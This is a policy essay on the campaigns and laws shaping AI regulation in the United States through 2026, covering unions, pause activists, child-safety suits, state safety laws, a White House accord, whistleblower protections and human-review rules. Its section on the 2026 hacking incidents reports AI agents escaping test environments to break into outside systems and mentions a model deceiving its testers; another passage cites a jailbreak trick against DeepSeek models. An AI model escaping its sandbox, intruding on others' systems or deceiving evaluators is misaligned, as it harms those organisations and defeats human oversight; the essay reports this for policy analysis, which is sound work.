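In October 2025 the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, began a campaign for state laws that would let unions bargain over how employers use AI, make employers disclose that use and protect creative work. It does not ask for a ban on AI. The Writers Guild and SAG-AFTRA, which represent Hollywood's screenwriters and actors, have narrower demands. They want people to keep writing the scripts, and they want studios to get performers' consent and pay them before using AI to copy them. A ballot measure proposed in California, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, covered both labour and safety concerns. Its drafters treated job losses and the loss of human control as the same kind of harm, because in both cases AI companies keep the profits and other people suffer the consequences.

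PauseAI, which began in the Netherlands in 2023, wants an international agreement to stop training the most powerful systems until researchers know how to make them safe and the public has a say over them. Stop AI, a group in the San Francisco Bay Area, wants a permanent ban on AI that surpasses people. Unlike Stop AI, PauseAI would accept a safe version of the technology, but for now the two groups ask for much the same thing.

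PauseAI and Stop AI are both small. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's American branch, has said that people who understand the issue tend not to like protesting, according to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* In 2025 a handful of activists in California, Britain and India went on hunger strike, one of them for a week outside Google DeepMind's London office. OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices that year over a threat purportedly made by a senior member of Stop AI. Both groups condemned violence.

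Most people who worry about catastrophic risk have instead worked inside governments and AI companies. Transformer credits this approach with the testing and disclosure rules in the European Union's AI Act, with Britain's AI Security Institute and with President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump rescinded. Some of these insiders don't want a mass movement, because they expect it to attract people who misunderstand the problem.

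Residents who oppose data centres usually complain about noise, water use, lost farmland and higher electricity bills. Many would be satisfied if the company built somewhere else. Authors, newspapers, artists and record companies want AI developers to ask permission and pay before they train models on their work. These demands have little to do with whether the models are dangerous.

Concern about child safety has drawn in people who otherwise support the AI industry. Matthew and Maria Raine, whose 16-year-old son died by suicide in April 2025 after long exchanges with a chatbot, sued OpenAI for wrongful death and testified to Congress, according to Woolf, in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*. Some evangelical Christians object that people should not build something meant to supersede them. But a group of ministers who wrote to the White House in May 2025 wanted the AI revolution to speed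 up, as long as it did so responsibly. The Alliance for a Better Future, a coalition launched in early 2026, also calls itself pro-innovation. Its members include the Heritage Foundation and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, and it wants "common-sense" guardrails, according to Axios' *New conservative group launches push for tougher AI rules*.

In March 2026 many of these groups signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration, the broadest attempt so far to agree on common demands. Its signers, who include unions, religious leaders, and figures from both the left and the right, want companies to be legally liable for harm and to protect children. They would also prohibit superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until scientists broadly agree that companies can build it safely and the public accepts it. That condition fits PauseAI's position, but most of the other demands would make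 sense even to someone who thinks superintelligence is impossible.

In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research and advocacy group, organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signers accuse Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first, weakening its safety pledges, and lobbying for regulation that serves its own interests. They conclude that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company." More than 1,000 people signed within a week. One is Nate Soares, whose institute wants a worldwide halt to superintelligence. Another, according to *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026), is Guillaume Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos, who campaigns for faster development. A third, Igor Babuschkin, co-founded xAI, one of Anthropic's competitors. The signers probably include both people with moral objections and people who stand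 to gain commercially, whom Yandle calls Baptists and bootleggers.

The signers don't ask for any rule, so they could directly change only what investors, employees and the public thought of Anthropic. The company sold its first shares the next day and raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The statement didn't deter many investors, though it might still influence lawmakers. Anthropic had warned investors in its prospectus that its technology could pose existential risks.

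### What people tell pollsters

Large majorities support regulation when pollsters ask about it. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80 percent of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development. Pew found the same year that half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, and a tenth were more excited than concerned. In Britain, the Ada Lovelace Institute found that 72 percent would feel more comfortable with AI if there were laws on it, up from 62 percent in 2023.

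Campaigners' figures are less reliable, though they point the same way. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, commissioned a 2025 poll in which 64 percent of Americans said it should never be built, or not until it is proven safe. The Alliance for a Better Future claims in its launch video that 83 percent of Americans worry about where AI is heading.

None of these questions made anyone choose between AI rules and something else they cared about, such as taxes or petrol prices. People can favour a rule for years without basing their vote on it. The surveys also predate the hacking incidents of summer 2026, which probably made worry about AI more common and more intense.

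### Rules that unions and parents won

Unions that could stop work have won the clearest victories. In 2023 the Writers Guild went on strike for 148 days, and SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, for 118. The studios had first offered the writers an annual meeting to discuss new technology. Under the contract that ended the writers' strike, studios can't treat AI output as a writer's work, so they can't use it to cut a writer's credit or pay. They also can't make writers use AI, and they must disclose when material they give writers was generated by AI. Actors won a right to consent and payment when a studio makes a digital replica of them, and California put part of this into law in 2024 with SAG-AFTRA's support.

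The unions deserve nearly all the credit for these terms, because nobody else was pressing the studios for them. But the terms protect incomes and control over one's own likeness and don't make AI less dangerous. They also bind only the companies that signed the contracts.

A profession can also win a rule that keeps AI out of its work. In August 2025 Illinois barred AI from providing therapy, with the backing of the state's social workers' association. Licensed therapists may still use it for tasks such as scheduling. The law is a real safety standard, since chatbots have given bad advice to people in distress, but it also protects the therapists' trade. Whether it reduces harm depends on how many people see a therapist instead of using a chatbot and how many get no help.

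California has responded to workers' fears about jobs separately from its safety laws. In May 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to prepare workers and small firms for disruption (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order to prepare workers and businesses*, 2026). On 30 September he signed further worker protections related to AI (Governor of California, *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger*, 2026).

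Parents got companies to change their products before they got laws changed. OpenAI introduced parental controls within weeks of the Raines' lawsuit. Character.AI, whose chatbots play companions and fictional characters, faced similar suits and stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations. Both companies acted before a court had decided anything, presumably because they feared what a jury or a legislature might do.

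California's first law on companion chatbots followed in October 2025. It requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind minors every three hours that they are talking to a machine. Common Sense Media, a child-safety group, withdrew its support after lawmakers weakened the bill, and Governor Newsom vetoed the stricter bill the group preferred. In September 2026 he signed 13 more bills on how children use social media and AI, one of which makes companies liable if they fail to protect a child from harm, according to CalMatters' *What bills did Gavin Newsom sign into law* (2026). The parents clearly played a part, because they supplied the cases and much of the testimony. It's too early to know whether fewer children are getting hurt.

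### Safety laws for the largest developers

The first laws meant to prevent an AI catastrophe began with people who worried about one, rather than with unions or protesters. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety was one of the sponsors of Senate Bill 1047, by the San Francisco senator Scott Wiener. According to LegiPlex, the bill would have barred developers from releasing a very large model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and required an independent audit every year from 2026. Developers would also have needed a way to shut a model down and faced clearer liability for harm.

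The bill divided Silicon Valley, and several of the largest developers fought it fiercely, according to the Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Orders California Agencies to Develop New AI Safety Plans* (2026), a republished CalMatters report. SAG-AFTRA urged Newsom to sign it, although it would not have saved any actor's job. He vetoed it in September 2024. He agreed in his veto letter that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but argued that the bill might hold back innovation at large companies.

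Newsom then convened a group of academics, who published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). According to CalMatters, the recommendations in the group's draft included testing advanced models with an independent party and considering whistleblower protections and a system to alert the government when a company develops dangerous capabilities. Wiener said he was considering which recommendations to put into his next bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025.

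Under SB 53, the largest developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, report certain critical safety incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers, according to the Governor of California (2026). Catastrophic here means on the scale of 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. The law does not require independent testing, and lawmakers removed a requirement for audits from 2030 that was in an earlier version of the bill. So researchers shaped much of the law, and the firms' opposition to SB 1047 helps to explain these omissions.

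The leading firms found the result acceptable, partly because several of them already published such plans. Anthropic, which has been accused of lobbying for self-serving rules, endorsed the bill. In Salop and Scheffman's account, a firm gains from a standard that it already meets and its rivals don't. SB 53 is poorly suited to keeping out newcomers, because it applies only to the biggest developers. It could slightly burden a big rival that had no plan, but publishing one costs very little compared with training a model.

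Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, wanted it to bar companies from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk, much as SB 1047 would have. The Legislature passed their version in June 2025. Technology companies lobbied against it, and Governor Kathy Hochul insisted on text closer to California's law before she signed it that December. From 2027, large developers must publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The law also creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee these developers. Illinois has a similar law. The sponsors and the safety groups behind them got New York to pass a law, and the industry probably got the ban on risky releases removed.

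| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (2025) | RAISE Act (2025) | White House accord (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not included |
| Incident reports to government | Yes | Yes | Yes, within 72 hours | Not included |
| Outside audit | Every year | No | No | Yes |
| Ability to shut a model down | Yes | No | No | Not included |
| Bar on releasing a model with unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No | No |
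| Legal force | None, after the veto | In force | From 2027 | None |

### After the hacking incidents

In the summer of 2026 AI companies disclosed that their own agents had broken into other organisations' computers. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and got into outside systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta disclosed similar incidents. Early in September a researcher resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called for the industry to slow down, and several other industry leaders agreed.

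Newsom signed two laws that month. SB 813 lets the state certify independent organisations to check AI models for safety, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. Neither law requires AI companies to hire these organisations or auditors. Lawmakers introduced both bills in 2025, before the incidents, so the incidents can't have prompted them, though they may have made the bills easier to sign.

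On 18 September he went further, at least on paper. In the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), he set deadlines in 2027 for putting the two laws into effect and gave officials until 16 November to advise him on four possible changes to the law:

- making large developers host independent verifiers in their laboratories, who would carry out regular audits;
- having independent verifiers check the safety plans, transparency reports and risk assessments that developers must already file;
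- requiring a kill switch, which verifiers would keep testing;
- adding a range of "loss-of-control" incidents, in which a system acts outside its operators' control, to those that companies must report.

The last item shows a gap in SB 53. The law counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. An agent that breaks into another company's servers usually injures nobody, so most of the first serious incidents after the law took effect fell outside that definition. Developers disclosed them voluntarily, but some had gone unnoticed for months.

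The order imposed no duty on any company, but it revived outside audits and the kill switch, which Newsom had turned down in SB 1047. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, attributes his change of mind to growing public alarm. In the order, he cited the hacking, apparent attempts to make bioweapons with AI, and calls from industry leaders for tougher rules. He did not mention PauseAI, the unions or any other campaign.

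Incidents therefore seem to have prompted Newsom to act when he did, and the safety groups behind SB 1047 seem to have shaped much of what he proposed. Without their bill he might still have asked for recommendations, but officials would have had less to build on. He was also widely expected to run for president, which gave him a reason to look tougher than Trump.

The officials delivered an 85-page report in November. Four lawmakers drafted bills from it, and on 1 December Newsom said he would issue another order the following week so that agencies could prepare before the bills passed (Wolffe, 2026, *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules*). Senator Jerry McNerney has proposed mandatory safety evaluations. Senator Josh Becker has proposed a bill to pace AI development, which is the closest of the proposals to what PauseAI wants. Xavier Becerra, who succeeds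 Newsom in January, has promised to write "robust standards, independent verification, full incident reporting and real shutdown authority" into law. If he does, California will have adopted most of SB 1047's provisions about two years after Newsom vetoed the bill.

### The White House accord

Trump called the demands for a slowdown a "conspiracy", and he didn't want new rules either. On 29 September he and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence instead. Companies that train and deploy the most advanced models agreed to four layers of checks:

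- controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including whether it gets into other systems in unintended ways;
- an internal team that tests whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that does the same;
- an independent committee of the company's board, which receives all the reports and makes sure that somebody fixes the problems.

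These commitments concern safety but are not a binding safety standard. Trump called them "morally binding", and the accord leaves open whether to turn them into law later. Amodei called the accord "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, praised the companies for accepting responsibility, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

The incidents were the immediate cause of the accord, and its clause about getting into outside systems refers fairly directly to them. Much of the rest came from the companies. Anthropic and OpenAI had already said that they would accept outside monitoring, so the accord probably changed more for Meta and xAI. Organised opponents had little direct influence on it, but they may have had some indirectly, because a president who rejects regulation has more reason to offer a voluntary deal when a state as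 large as California is drafting a law.

Outside audits are the most useful part of the accord if the auditors are independent. A company that chooses and pays its own auditor can choose a lenient one. California's register could help, since AB 1405 sets standards of independence, but the accord doesn't require companies to use auditors who meet them. According to Mascellino, the accord also leaves the companies to work out standards and best practices for AI safety at regular meetings, so an auditor may be checking a firm against standards that the firm helped to write.

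### Data centres that residents stopped

Opposition to data centres has stopped more projects than it has improved. Data Center Watch, which tracks these disputes, counted $18 billion of projects blocked and $46 billion delayed by local opposition between May 2024 and March 2025. In the next three months, it counted $98 billion blocked or delayed. These are developers' announced costs, and some of the projects might have failed anyway, but the number of disputes is rising. In August 2025, St Charles, Missouri, banned new data centres for a year, and other towns have tightened their zoning rules on noise, height and distance from homes.

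Such limits are not AI safety rules, and a project that one town rejects often moves to another. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a large data centre after residents complained about its water use. The developer then said that it would build on county land outside the city and use air cooling, which needs far less water but generally more electricity.

In Memphis, Tennessee, the dispute over an AI data centre was about harm to people. Elon Musk's xAI powered the data centre with gas turbines that had no air-pollution permit. Civil rights and environmental groups threatened to sue in June 2025, and in July the county health department issued a permit for 15 turbines with limits on their emissions. The company had applied for the permit in January, so the opponents probably can't take full credit for it, but they drew attention to the turbines that were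 already running.

A few politicians want to slow AI itself by restricting data centres. Senator Bernie Sanders called in December 2025 for a national moratorium on building them. A national moratorium could in principle affect the safety of the models, because training needs enormous computing power, but a local ban doesn't if developers can build in the next county. Newsom also signed new state laws on data centres in September 2026.

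### The fight over federal pre-emption

The opponents' largest defensive victory was keeping states free to regulate AI. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed Trump's budget bill with a clause that would have barred states from regulating AI for ten years. Some members had not noticed the clause, including Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican congresswoman from Georgia, who said she would have voted against the bill if she had known. Woolf describes an alliance against the clause that included union leaders, Democrats such as Sanders, religious conservatives and the populist broadcaster Steve Bannon. Seventeen Republican governors signed a letter against it. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, objected that the clause would undo a law her state had just passed to protect children.

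Senator Ted Cruz, who supported the clause, negotiated a compromise with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee that would have cut the ban to five years and added some exemptions. The compromise fell apart after Bannon and others protested to Blackburn's office. The Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause. That margin exaggerates how easily the ban was defeated, because by then senators knew it would fail. Republicans held 53 seats, so with the Democrats united against the ban, four Republican votes were enough to remove it. Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson had already come out against it, and Blackburn's vote would be the fourth.

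This coalition blocked a ten-year ban on state AI rules but did not win any new rule itself. The effect on safety law was still large, because Newsom signed SB 53 less than three months later and Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December. The ban would probably have stopped both laws or, in the Senate's version, made the states give up federal money to have them. Most members of the coalition cared about children, jobs or states' rights, and they protected a law about catastrophic risk more or less by accident.

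In December 2025 Trump tried again to block state AI laws by ordering the Justice Department to challenge them in court, but a president's order can't cancel a state law by itself. In early 2026 his administration published a proposed legislative framework that would pre-empt state AI laws and create no new regulator, according to the AGORA database entry *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). Newsom called on Congress to adopt California's rules as a national minimum, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight* (2026). His office pointed out that no federal law required AI companies to report dangerous incidents. If Congress pre-empted state laws without adding such a duty, nobody outside the companies would have a right to be told about these incidents.

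### The industry's political money

Part of the industry has tried to make supporting regulation risky for politicians. In August 2025 Meta, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the AI company Perplexity, OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman and others pledged $200 million to two new super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, the network backed by Andreessen Horowitz, Perplexity and Brockman, began with more than $100 million. Its first target was Alex Bores, who was running for Congress after sponsoring the RAISE Act.

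Other companies and groups have funded the opposite side. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative coalition, planned to spend at least eight figures in 2026, or between $10 million and $100 million. The industry's pledge was therefore two to twenty times the coalition's budget.

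Spending against Bores could not undo the RAISE Act, but it could make other legislators less willing to sponsor a similar bill. This effect would be almost invisible, because nobody can count the bills that legislators decide not to write. California offers some evidence that the effect has limits. Newsom, who wants to run for higher office, and Becerra, who had just finished a statewide campaign, both moved towards stricter rules in the autumn of 2026, after the hackings, while the industry was still spending.

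## Which of these routes are open in AI

Opponents of nuclear power could question engineers because a reactor needed a licence and the public had a right to a hearing. No American AI company needs a licence to train or release a model, so opponents of AI have to rely on substitutes for these hearings.

### Hearings without a licence

The emergency-cooling hearings gave the Union of Concerned Scientists access to documents, a chance to question the people who had done the calculations, and a written rule at the end. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the idea behind California's SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check it. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds signs of a consensus on published safety plans, with bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as well as the laws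 in California, New York and Illinois. None of the substitutes in AI combines all three features of the cooling hearings.

| Substitute | Who sees the evidence | Who can ask questions | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports (California; New York and Illinois from 2027) | State officials | State officials | A fine for failing to report |
| Yearly audit (Illinois, from 2028) | The auditor; the state gets a redacted copy and can ask for more | The auditor | A published summary and redacted report |
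| Model report (European Union) | The EU's AI Office | The AI Office | Enforcement, since August 2026 |
| Lawsuit | The plaintiff's lawyers, often under seal | The plaintiff's lawyers, with witnesses under oath | A verdict or a settlement |

The Illinois audit sounds most like a licensing review, but the auditor checks only whether the company wrote, published and followed its safety plan, not whether its models are safe. The law firm Akerman compares the law to securities regulation, which makes companies disclose risks and leaves buyers to judge them. Companies must also file a disclosure statement before operating a large model in Illinois, but the state can't reject the model as too dangerous.

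Incident reports depend on the company noticing a problem and the law covering it. No federal law requires companies to report dangerous AI behaviour, so reporting relies on older disclosure rules. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) explains what these cover. A listed company must report a cyberattack within four business days if it matters to investors, and every state requires notice when personal data leak. A model that deceives its testers triggers neither rule. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), whistleblower advocates write that OpenAI disclosed its agents' break-in at the AI company Hugging Face only after Hugging Face had announced it.

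Lawsuits can force companies to disclose more. Authors who sued Anthropic over copyright established that it had downloaded more than seven million pirated books, and the company settled for $1.5 billion in 2025. But a lawsuit requires someone who has already suffered harm, and a settlement usually ends the questioning. Copyright cases also produce evidence about training data, from which the public learns little about whether a model might escape its operators' control.

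Outsiders have no place to ask questions that must be answered. Illinois could create one cheaply before 2028 by letting outside groups send questions to the auditor and requiring the published report to answer them. The Cambridge review board worked similarly, though its members also had to make a decision.

### Protection for insiders

Coal miners' unions got safety rules enforced partly because their contracts made it harder to sack a miner who complained. Few AI researchers have a union, so those who complain rely on the law and on being hard to replace.

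*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. He and 12 other current and former AI employees then signed an open letter complaining that whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking, while many of the risks the signatories feared weren't yet illegal.

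The law has improved since, but unevenly:

- In California, SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing or managing risk if they report a danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. The danger has to be catastrophic in the law's sense. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies.
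- Other employees in California have protection if they report that the company broke a law. This includes breaking its own safety plan, because SB 53 makes the plan binding.
- Illinois will have similar protections from 2027, and may also protect someone who goes to the press.
- Federal law protects government employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to the public. It has no equivalent for employees of AI companies.

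Senator Chuck Grassley's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would extend the "substantial and specific" standard to AI employees. It went to a Senate committee in May 2025, and 22 groups later wrote in support, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In June 2026 Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes.

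The protection for reporting a broken safety plan could matter most, since it lets any employee in California act as an inspector. But employees can enforce only what the company has promised, so a vague plan leaves them little to enforce. According to Ziosi, one of the choices California still faces in carrying out the law is how detailed the plans must be.

A dispute at OpenAI shows another gap. Two days after the White House accord, which commits companies to outside evaluation, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Jasmine Wang and Tomek Korbak. The company said they had broken clear policies on sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). The researchers say OpenAI punished them for speaking up about safety (Huo, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). Koch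 adds that Korbak had been a contact for an evaluator investigating the Hugging Face break-in. Balesni says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organisations.

Outsiders can't tell who is right. But even if the researchers' account is true, SB 53 probably wouldn't have helped, because it doesn't protect disclosures to outside evaluators. An audit is much weaker if employees are afraid to talk to the auditor. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in secrecy, since evaluators handle information that thieves and competitors want. Lawmakers could respect that interest by protecting only disclosures to auditors on an approved list.

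### Requiring a person to check the machine

The closest AI equivalent to requiring a driver in the cab is a law requiring a person to review an AI system's decision. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. Since 2025, California has required a licensed doctor or other qualified health professional to make the decision when a health insurer refuses treatment as medically unnecessary. The state's medical association sponsored that law, so the safety argument was, as usual, mixed with a professional interest.

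Assigning people to review decisions doesn't guarantee that they will examine each one. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, over two months, doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims flagged by software, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

Careful reviewers also tend to follow an AI system's suggestions. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms alongside suggestions, some deliberately wrong, that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists chose the correct category 82 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and 46 percent when it was wrong. The least experienced did so 80 and 20 percent of the time, respectively.

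These numbers show when a review helps. Let a be the share of cases the machine gets right. A review improves on the machine alone if

0.82a + 0.46(1 − a) > a

which holds only if a is below about 72 percent. For the least experienced group the limit is about 50 percent. Above those limits, the reviewers spoil more correct answers than they rescue wrong ones. It was a laboratory test with a strict measure, though, since a rating one category off counted as an error even if it wouldn't have changed the patient's treatment.

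Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) found much the same in a meta-analysis of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination did better when people outperformed the AI and worse when the AI outperformed them. A human-review rule is therefore likely to become less useful as the AI improves, as did the rule requiring a flight engineer in every heavy airliner.

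A better rule could require companies to plant known errors in the material their reviewers check and publish how many the reviewers catch. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, by inserting images of fake weapons into scans. The rule would also protect reviewers' jobs on more honest terms, because a company could not meet the standard by having one tired person approve everything.

### Do leading firms want rules for their rivals?

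Some critics suspect that leading AI companies support regulation because it would hurt smaller competitors. The suspicion is reasonable for some rules. A licensing agency of the kind Sam Altman proposed in 2023 would make it harder for new companies to enter the market. A company can easily add a kill switch to a model that runs on its own servers, but anyone can download the files of an open-weight model, and nobody can switch off the copies on other people's computers. Requiring a kill switch for every model would in effect ban open-weight releases.

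It fits the laws that have passed much less well. SB 53's main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Suppose compliance and an audit cost $10 million a year, an invented figure. The burden would be heaviest for companies just over the threshold, at 2 percent of revenue, compared with 0.02 percent for a company that earns $50 billion. An audit is also a fixed cost, whereas rivals' prices rise in Salop and Scheffman's model because each extra sale becomes more expensive.

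The large developers' fight against SB 1047 and the industry's super PACs are also evidence against the theory as a general account. Elon Musk supported SB 1047 although it would have covered his own company.

A leading company's sincerity is hardest to judge when it supports an industry-wide slowdown, because it would lose more sales than any rival but could also preserve its lead. Backing a rule that bound it more tightly than its rivals would be strong evidence of sincerity, but companies rarely do this.

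### What people would use instead

Coal was clearly more dangerous than the reactors it replaced. In AI, the answer depends on which harm a restriction is meant to prevent.

For deliberate misuse, the substitute may well be worse. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which releases its models for download. When testers used a common trick for getting round refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. The center is a US government body with an interest in American models comparing well, and newer models may behave differently.

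Suppose a rule halves the American rate to 4 percent, but a share s of malicious users switch to the open model. Compliance is then

0.04(1 − s) + 0.94s

which exceeds the original 8 percent if s is more than about 4.4 percent. If the open model is less capable, so that each answer does half as much harm, the limit is about 9 percent. Switching is easy. After Italy blocked ChatGPT in 2023, downloads of software that hides a user's location reportedly rose by 400 percent.

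For loss of control, delay could instead reduce harm. If the danger grows with a model's ability, people who can't have the newest system will use an older and safer one, as long as nobody else builds the dangerous system in the meantime. When one country pauses and its nearest rival is m months behind, the pause can gain at most about m months before the rival catches up. This is why PauseAI asks for an international agreement. A pause also gives up whatever good the delayed model would have done, in medicine for example, and campaigners seldom count that.

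### Harrison's comparisons

The researcher Charlie Harrison, who has taken part in AI protests, asked in 2023 whether earlier movements suggest that protest could slow AI. He looked for technologies that had strong commercial or geopolitical backing and whose opponents feared a catastrophe. He rejected comparisons with electricity or the printing press because large companies and rival governments did not drive their early development. For each case, he estimated how many percentage points protest had added to the chance that the technology would be restrained.

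| Case | Points added by protest |
|---|---|
| Harvard's cancelled experiment on reflecting sunlight | 30–60 |
| Europe's halt on new modified crops | 30–50 |
| President Reagan's move towards nuclear arms control | 20–40 |
| Germany's nuclear phase-out | 10–30 |
| Early national bans on CFCs, which damage the ozone layer | 5–25 |
| Sweden's decision not to build nuclear weapons | 1–15 |

His most detailed comparison was with modified crops, based on 70 to 80 hours of reading and a survey of six historians. He noted how much coverage small protests got, as well as the food scares and the Green parties' help. He spent only a few hours on each of the other cases.

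One critic pointed out that Harrison's first calculation exaggerated the effect of protest by treating restraint as certain once people had protested, and Harrison revised it. Another argued that AI is more like the railways, because governments see it as vital to competitiveness and companies could spend billions defending it. He wanted campaigners to copy the ozone case, in which scientists largely agreed first. Others said that a dangerous AI system would have to be stopped before anyone used it, whereas people had used CFCs and nuclear power for decades.

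Two of Harrison's judgements need updating. In 2023 he thought the AI lobby was probably weaker than the biotechnology lobby had been. The biotechnology lobby spent more than $140 million in the United States between 1998 and 2003, and the AI industry's super PAC pledges of 2025 already exceed that. But he also named the lack of political allies as the main obstacle to a pause, and some politicians now want to slow AI down.

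A larger problem with using his estimates here is that Harrison measured whether protest helped to stop a technology, not whether fewer people got hurt. On his scale, Europe's crop halt and Germany's phase-out are among the successes, but researchers found no health danger from the crops, and the phase-out probably caused more deaths. So the comparisons are evidence that protest can help to stop a technology, but not that it will make AI safer.

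### Should the coalition be broad?

Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, opposes building a popular movement for AI safety. According to Transformer, he told readers in 2025 that misguided proposals would probably capture such a movement, and that it "exposes reasonable AI safety organisations to association with perceived crackpot protesters." Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who works on AI, expects people who understand the problem poorly to overwhelm the movement, and gives the argument over data centres' water use as an example.

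Cathy Rogers, of the research group Social Change Lab, thinks experts underestimate the public. She points to the climate movement, in which groups with very different methods agreed on the goal of slowing global warming. AI's critics have no such shared goal, and Rogers is unsure whether they could agree on one. PauseAI's American branch accepts people with any worry about AI so long as they support its proposed solution, and it tries not to side with either political party.

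The older cases give some support to both camps. In the 2025 fight over federal pre-emption, people who cared about children and states' rights saved laws on catastrophic risk, which safety groups could hardly have done alone. The robotaxi bill SB 1246 is also encouraging, because lawmakers cut the clauses with the most jobs at stake and kept most of the safety ones. But a partner who wants money can settle separately. Massachusetts put part of its ride-hailing fee towards helping taxis, and Anthropic paid the authors who had sued it. Harrison recommended artists as allies for AI protesters, and they could add numbers and publicity. However, paying every artist fairly would not make the models safer, and some of the coalition would then stop campaigning.

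### Radical and moderate groups

Researchers call the confrontational part of a movement its radical flank. Simpson and colleagues (2022) ran experiments in which people read about invented animal-rights and climate groups. Support for a moderate group rose when a second group used radical tactics, apparently because the moderates looked reasonable by comparison.

Social Change Lab found a similar effect outside the laboratory when it surveyed people in Britain before and after the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted a London motorway in 2022. Support for the moderate group Friends of the Earth rose from about 50 to 53 percent, and the rise was largest among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil. According to Transformer, the lab also credits Insulate Britain's unpopular road blockades with raising the profile of home insulation and helping moderate groups win policy changes.

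Violence seems to have the opposite effect to the disruption covered in these studies. Wasow (2020) estimated that violent protests in 1968 moved 1.5 to 7.9 percent of white American voters towards the Republicans, enough to decide that year's presidential election.

AI campaigners have a further reason for restraint. Greenpeace had few sympathisers inside seed companies, but many AI employees share the protesters' fears and are the people most likely to know about a hidden fault. A threat against their office could silence them. Peaceful disruption is less likely to do so. The hunger strikers who protested outside AI companies in 2025 put only themselves at risk.

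### Predictions

If the older cases are a fair guide, the following should happen:

- If Illinois keeps its audit law as written, most of the first reports will find that companies substantially complied, and by the end of 2029 no company will have withdrawn a model because of one.
- If California makes developers report loss-of-control incidents that injure nobody, the state will receive more reports in the first full year than companies published in 2026. Most of the rise will come from better reporting, and some campaigners will cite it as proof that AI has become more dangerous.
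- If Congress adopts Grassley's standard in 2027, at least one AI employee will have filed a public retaliation case under it by the end of 2029. If it doesn't, disputes like the one at OpenAI will keep ending without any official finding on whether the employees' warnings were right.
- If a state requires human review of AI decisions without testing the reviewers, they will overturn fewer than one decision in ten, and nobody will be able to tell from that figure whether the machine is good or the reviewers are inattentive.
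- If the next federal pre-emption bill spares child-safety laws but overrides laws like SB 53, at least one prominent conservative group that fought the 2025 version will drop its opposition.
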